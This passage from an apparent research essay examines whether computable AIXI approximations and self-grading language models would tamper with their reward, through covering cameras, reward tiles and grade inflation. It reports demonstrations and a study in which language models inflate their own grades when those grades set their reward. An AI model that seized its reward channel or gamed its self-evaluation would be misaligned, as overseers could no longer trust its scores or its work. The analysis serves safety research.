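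The programmers also need a way to find the best first program. A limit of 100 bits allows about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates, and nobody knows ρ well enough to calculate their values. Programmers would probably have to run some candidates, measure how well they did, and keep the best. These measurements would depend on sensors and records, and a candidate that could alter the records might score higher than one that did the task. The programmers' procedure would then favour that candidate even if it did not value the score.

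## Computable approximations of AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, and so are the embedded versions that rely on an oracle. To build a working agent, a programmer has to replace every uncomputable part with a procedure that finishes in the time available. The resulting agent may lack whatever would lead AIXI to seize its reward.

AIXI has four of the five properties that matter here: it receives reward while it acts, it plans explicitly to get more reward, some of its hypotheses describe the reward channel, and it can have a long horizon. An agent must also explore enough to find out how its reward works, which AIXI's definition does not guarantee.

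### AIXItl

Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, keeps as much of AIXI as possible but takes a huge amount of computing time. In each cycle it runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl ignores a program's estimates unless it has a proof that they are never too high, and it takes the action with the highest remaining estimate. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe this as maximising a provable lower bound on the true value.

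There are about 2<sup>l+1</sup> programs to run. If l is 50, a computer running a billion programs per second needs 26 days for each action. If l is 100, which is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, it needs 80 trillion years. These figures exclude the time spent searching for proofs.

The need for proof can also change what the agent does. Suppose AIXI would expect a total reward of 95 from covering its camera and 60 from honest work. If AIXItl can prove only that covering the camera is worth at least 40 and honest work at least 58, it works honestly. It then behaves like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but only because it hasn't proved a higher value for covering the camera, which longer proofs might do. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow depends on the strength of its proof system.

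### A model made of trees

Veness and colleagues developed the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. They replaced the mixture of all programs with a much smaller mixture, and they sampled possible futures instead of searching all of them.

"A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" describes an agent that encodes actions, observations and rewards as bits. The agent's hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. One example tree uses only the last bit if that bit is 1, and the last two bits if it is 0. After the sequence 1110, the tree uses the final 10 and gives a probability of 0.3 that the next bit will be 1.

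The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If a 0 has followed some pattern a times and a 1 has followed it b times, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). After nine 1s and one 0, this is 9.5/11, or about 0.86.

Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in the universal prior. A tree's code has a 1 for every point where it branches and a 0 for every point where it stops before the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of two, the code for the example tree is 101, so its weight is 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/8.

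The number of trees grows very fast. There are 26 trees of depth three or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. The agent uses a method called context-tree weighting to avoid handling them one by one. It stores a single full tree with a count at every point, and works upwards from the bottom. At each point n it averages two options, which are to stop there or to look one bit further back:

$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

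Here P<sub>count</sub> is the probability of the data estimated from the counts at that node, and n0 and n1 are the node's two children. The value at the root exactly equals the weighted sum over all the trees. The time per bit is proportional to the depth of the trees rather than their number.

The trees read the action bits but never predict them, which copies AIXI's Cartesian boundary.

### Planning by simulation

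Veness and colleagues plan with Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation starts from the present history, chooses an action, draws a percept from the model, and repeats this up to a fixed number of steps. In situations it has already simulated, the planner picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat V_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}$$

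where V̂<sub>a</sub> is the action's average reward so far on a scale from 0 to 1, T counts the visits to the situation, T<sub>a</sub> counts the times the planner has tried the action there, and C sets how much it favours neglected actions. Suppose C is 0.2, one action has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries, and another has averaged 0.5 over 4 tries. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.72, so the planner looks at the neglected action next. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to those of the full search.

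The model also learns from each imagined percept during a simulation, and the program then undoes the change. Planning therefore accounts for the value of information. In a game called Tiger, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and the right answer 85 per cent of the time. If the agent listens once and opens the likelier door, the average reward for opening it is −6.5. After two matching answers, the average is about 6.7. The approximation learned to play Tiger nearly as well as possible, so it can give up a little reward to run the kind of test that Cohen's argument requires, provided that the benefit comes within a few steps.

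| Game | Search horizon while learning (steps) | Cycles of experience for near-optimal play | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tiger, with the agent starting in a chair | 4 | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

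The agent received no rules for these games, yet it matched or beat two rival learning methods on all the test games. In the version with the chair, it has to listen while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. There, a simpler planner that used the same model without building a search tree averaged -0.97 reward per cycle, while tree search averaged 3.97. The two planners did about equally well on most of the other games. Seizing a reward channel usually takes several steps in the right order, so it more closely resembles the game with the chair.

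The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

### What this agent could learn about its reward

Like AIXI, Monte-Carlo AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept and plans to increase it. If one of its actions pressed its own reward key, a small tree could learn this quickly. After three presses, each followed by a 1 in some reward bit, the estimated probability of another 1 in that bit would be 3.5/4, or 0.875.

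The agent could learn much less by watching. A trainer's sleeve touching the key and the agent pressing it produce different patterns of bits, with separate counts, so an accident with the sleeve would teach the agent nothing about pressing the key. No tree represents a key, wire or register that both events might involve. The trees only record which bits tend to follow which other bits, so the proximal and distal hypotheses about Cohen's camera cannot both appear in such a mixture as rival explanations.

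The trees also use only recent history, which in Pacman is the last 96 bits, or fewer than four cycles of 26 bits each. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* adds random exploration to its agent, because planning far enough ahead for the agent to explore on its own takes too much computing. At cycle t of learning, the agent acts at random with probability εγ<sup>t</sup>. In Tiger, ε is 0.99 and γ is 0.9999, which gives about 9,900 random actions over an unlimited run. The Pacman settings give about 100,000. An agent like this would press an unguarded reward key many times by chance, even if AIXI with the same experience would not choose to press it. If the agent found its reward key, that would therefore be little evidence about whether AIXI would explore, since the designers added the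 random actions.

The argument that this agent eventually earns nearly the best possible average reward applies only to worlds in which every mistake can be undone. It therefore doesn't apply if the operator would permanently cut off the agent's reward for tampering.

### Later approximations

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later approximations usually combine a tractable Bayesian mixture with tree search or another learning method. It also suggests learning the value of actions without a model of the world, perhaps with neural networks.

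*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an ideal model-free agent called AIQI. It predicts the total reward that will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Like AIXI, it uses a Bayesian mixture, but its hypotheses are about future reward rather than the environment. If AIQI counts reward over ten steps, it learns what an action earned only after ten steps, so it adds these totals to its history at least ten steps apart.

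Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of the best still available, if its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. So, as with Self-AIXI, the agent cannot work honestly for ever if it could always cover its camera and doing so would bring well over ε more per step. It would end up covering the camera even without any hypothesis about cameras. Unlike the result for Self-AIXI, which concerned the reward AIXI would expect, this one concerns the reward the environment actually gives. But the theorem would also hold if AIQI had broken itself or lost access to the camera, because it compares the agent's reward only with the best the agent can still achieve.

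A reflective oracle would meet the condition on AIQI's hypotheses. Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI. It has no oracle, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

### A tile that sets the reward

The first direct demonstration of wireheading in an approximation of AIXI came from AIXIjs (Aslanides, *AIXIJS*, 2016), a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser. The agent has to find a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward in a grid with walls, and it plans six steps ahead with tree search. In the wireheading demonstration, the grid also contains a blue tile. Once the agent steps on the tile, every later reward is the largest integer that the programming language handles safely, about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

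The agent first looked for the dispenser. When the blue tile came within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile. After that it did nothing useful, since "every action is bliss".

This confirms that a reward-maximising planner that foresees such a reward will take it. The experimenter supplied the foresight by giving the agent hypotheses that differ only in where the dispenser is, so the agent starts out certain of what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's inequality, this means P(DB) is 1. Nobody in the grid can take the reward back, so the demonstration leaves out the defence step and ends with the agent idle.

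The size of the reward also matters. The blue tile gives vastly more reward than the dispenser can, whereas AIXI's rewards have a fixed maximum. In another of Aslanides's demonstrations, the agent has a dogmatic prior that puts a high probability on traps in the neighbouring squares. A trap gives a reward of −5 per step and waiting gives −1, so the agent stays in its corner for the whole run. If it knew that the blue tile lay beyond those squares, it would set out even when 99.9999 per cent sure of a trap, because the remaining chance would give an expected reward of billions per step. If the maximum reward were 1, the same belief about traps would keep it in the corner.

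Approximations can also depart from the theory for no known reason. In the ordinary grid, two agents that seek unpredictable percepts earned more reward than the approximation of AIXI, though in theory AIXI should earn at least as much as any Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses. Aslanides gave the planner more simulations and got a similar result. He thought a programming error was unlikely and left the discrepancy unexplained.

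### Four ways to tamper

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended the demonstration with three more tiles. It defines an agent as partially embedded if its actions can affect its own sensors, reward program or beliefs as well as the outside world.

| What the tile changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Every later reward is the maximum |
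| The reward function | Every state of the world earns the maximum |
| The observation | The agent sees reward dispensers all around it |
| The observation function | Every location looks like a dispenser |

They first used causal diagrams to predict which of these changes would attract an agent. An agent has a reason to falsify its observations if its reward depends on them, but not if its reward depends on the true state of the world. In the simulations, the agent went to each of the four tiles when the diagrams predicted it would. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the tile, but they reached it when the planner's horizon was long enough.

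Majha and colleagues give no success rates and report no run in which the diagrams predict that the agent will ignore a tile. Such a run would be a better test of the diagrams, because any planner that predicts a high reward from a tile will step on it. The diagrams also show two ways of tampering with beliefs, such as editing the memory cell that stores them, but no tile represents either. The agents are embedded only in that a tile can swap one part of the simulator for another, and nothing in the grid can damage the planner.

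### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, state conditions under which controlling the reward channel is always better than doing the task. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Some manipulating action a<sub>w</sub> always brings a reward of 1, it is available in every state, and no honest action a brings more than r<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, an agent that always manipulates collects 1/(1 − γ). One that first takes an honest action collects at most r<sub>task</sub> at that step and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Writing Q for the best total reward after each first action, the difference is

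$$Q(a_w)-Q(a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Bigl(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

This holds even when γ is 0, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will manipulate its reward. The result depends on the manipulating action always being available. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.8 per step, which is worth 8 in total. If each use of the manipulating action brings a 5 per cent chance that someone shuts off the reward for good, always using it is worth about 6.9, so the agent does the honest work.

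Africa and Ting then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside score set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy.

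| Arrangement | What sets the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Outside score | No grades |
| Honest | Outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 in the control. The models already overrated their summaries when the grade did not affect their reward, so the link to reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 grade inflation. On film reviews, inflation under self-grading was only about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75.

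There is a simpler explanation for the inflation than that the models plan to maximise reward. Africa and Ting trained with REINFORCE, the rule Turner used in his argument, which strengthens whatever came before a high reward, and here a high grade always came just before a high reward. The update also strengthens the answer along with the grade, so a bad summary graded 1 is reinforced as much as a good summary graded 1. Models that already gave their summaries high grades had little new behaviour to discover. Africa and Ting suggest instead that ambiguous tasks make a sure reward comparatively attractive, and their data fit either explanation.

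The experiment shows that training can corrupt a model's work when the model writes its own reward. It gives little evidence about whether agents would seize their reward, because the experimenters connected the grade to the reward themselves, so the models did not have to find the channel or defend it from anyone. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only small models and a very simple form of tampering.

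### Which property goes first

| System | Receives reward while acting | Plans explicitly for reward | Hypotheses can represent the reward channel | Long horizon | Enough exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | Yes | Only through programs whose estimates it can prove | Yes, if its limits are large enough | Yes | Not guaranteed, as with AIXI |
| Monte-Carlo AIXI | Yes | Yes | Only as patterns in recent bits | No, 2 to 12 steps | In small games, through random actions that die out |
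| AIXIjs agent with the blue tile | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the programmer wrote the tile in | No, 6 steps | Not needed, since it knows what the tile does |
| AIQI | Yes | No | No, it predicts total reward directly | As long as its designers choose | Yes, through random actions that never stop |
| Self-grading language models | No, only the training update uses it | No | Not tested | No, one reward per round | Yes for summaries, where high grades came easily |

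Computable approximations of AIXI lose the ability to represent the reward channel before they lose the ability to plan exhaustively. The smallest of Veness and colleagues' games is a maze of four squares with two actions. A ten-step plan there has only 1,024 possible action sequences, so a computer could check them all, but the agent already uses a mixture of trees instead of AIXI's mixture of programs.

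More computation would lengthen the horizon only slowly. With four actions, there are 4,096 plans of six steps, about 17 million of twelve, and about 280 trillion of twenty-four. Tree search avoids evaluating most of these plans, but Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon alone hardly changed his agent's performance, because planning accurately over more steps requires exponentially more simulations.

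More computation would help the trees much less. Computation time grows only in proportion to a tree's depth, but deeper trees need far more experience. There are about a million patterns of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits. An agent that saw a new 40-bit pattern every second would need 35,000 years to see them all. AIXItl can in principle recover the missing hypotheses by raising its length limit, but each extra bit doubles the computation, and Christiano's estimate for locating an agent's outputs suggests that it would need thousands of extra bits.

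A better source of hypotheses would help more than a faster computer. Language models learn from human writing, which describes cameras, wires and people who press buttons. A reader of AIXI Labs' announcement suggested rebuilding Monte-Carlo AIXI around a language model, which would propose the available actions and write programs to compute the reward. A member of the lab replied that they already had roughly this idea and called it MC-AIXI-LLM. If the reward programs scored the model's account of the world, the agent would resemble Hibbard's, and covering a camera would gain it nothing unless the account was wrong. If the reward still arrived as a number from outside, the agent would plan explicitly for reward and have hypotheses about the reward channel that nobody had to write by hand.
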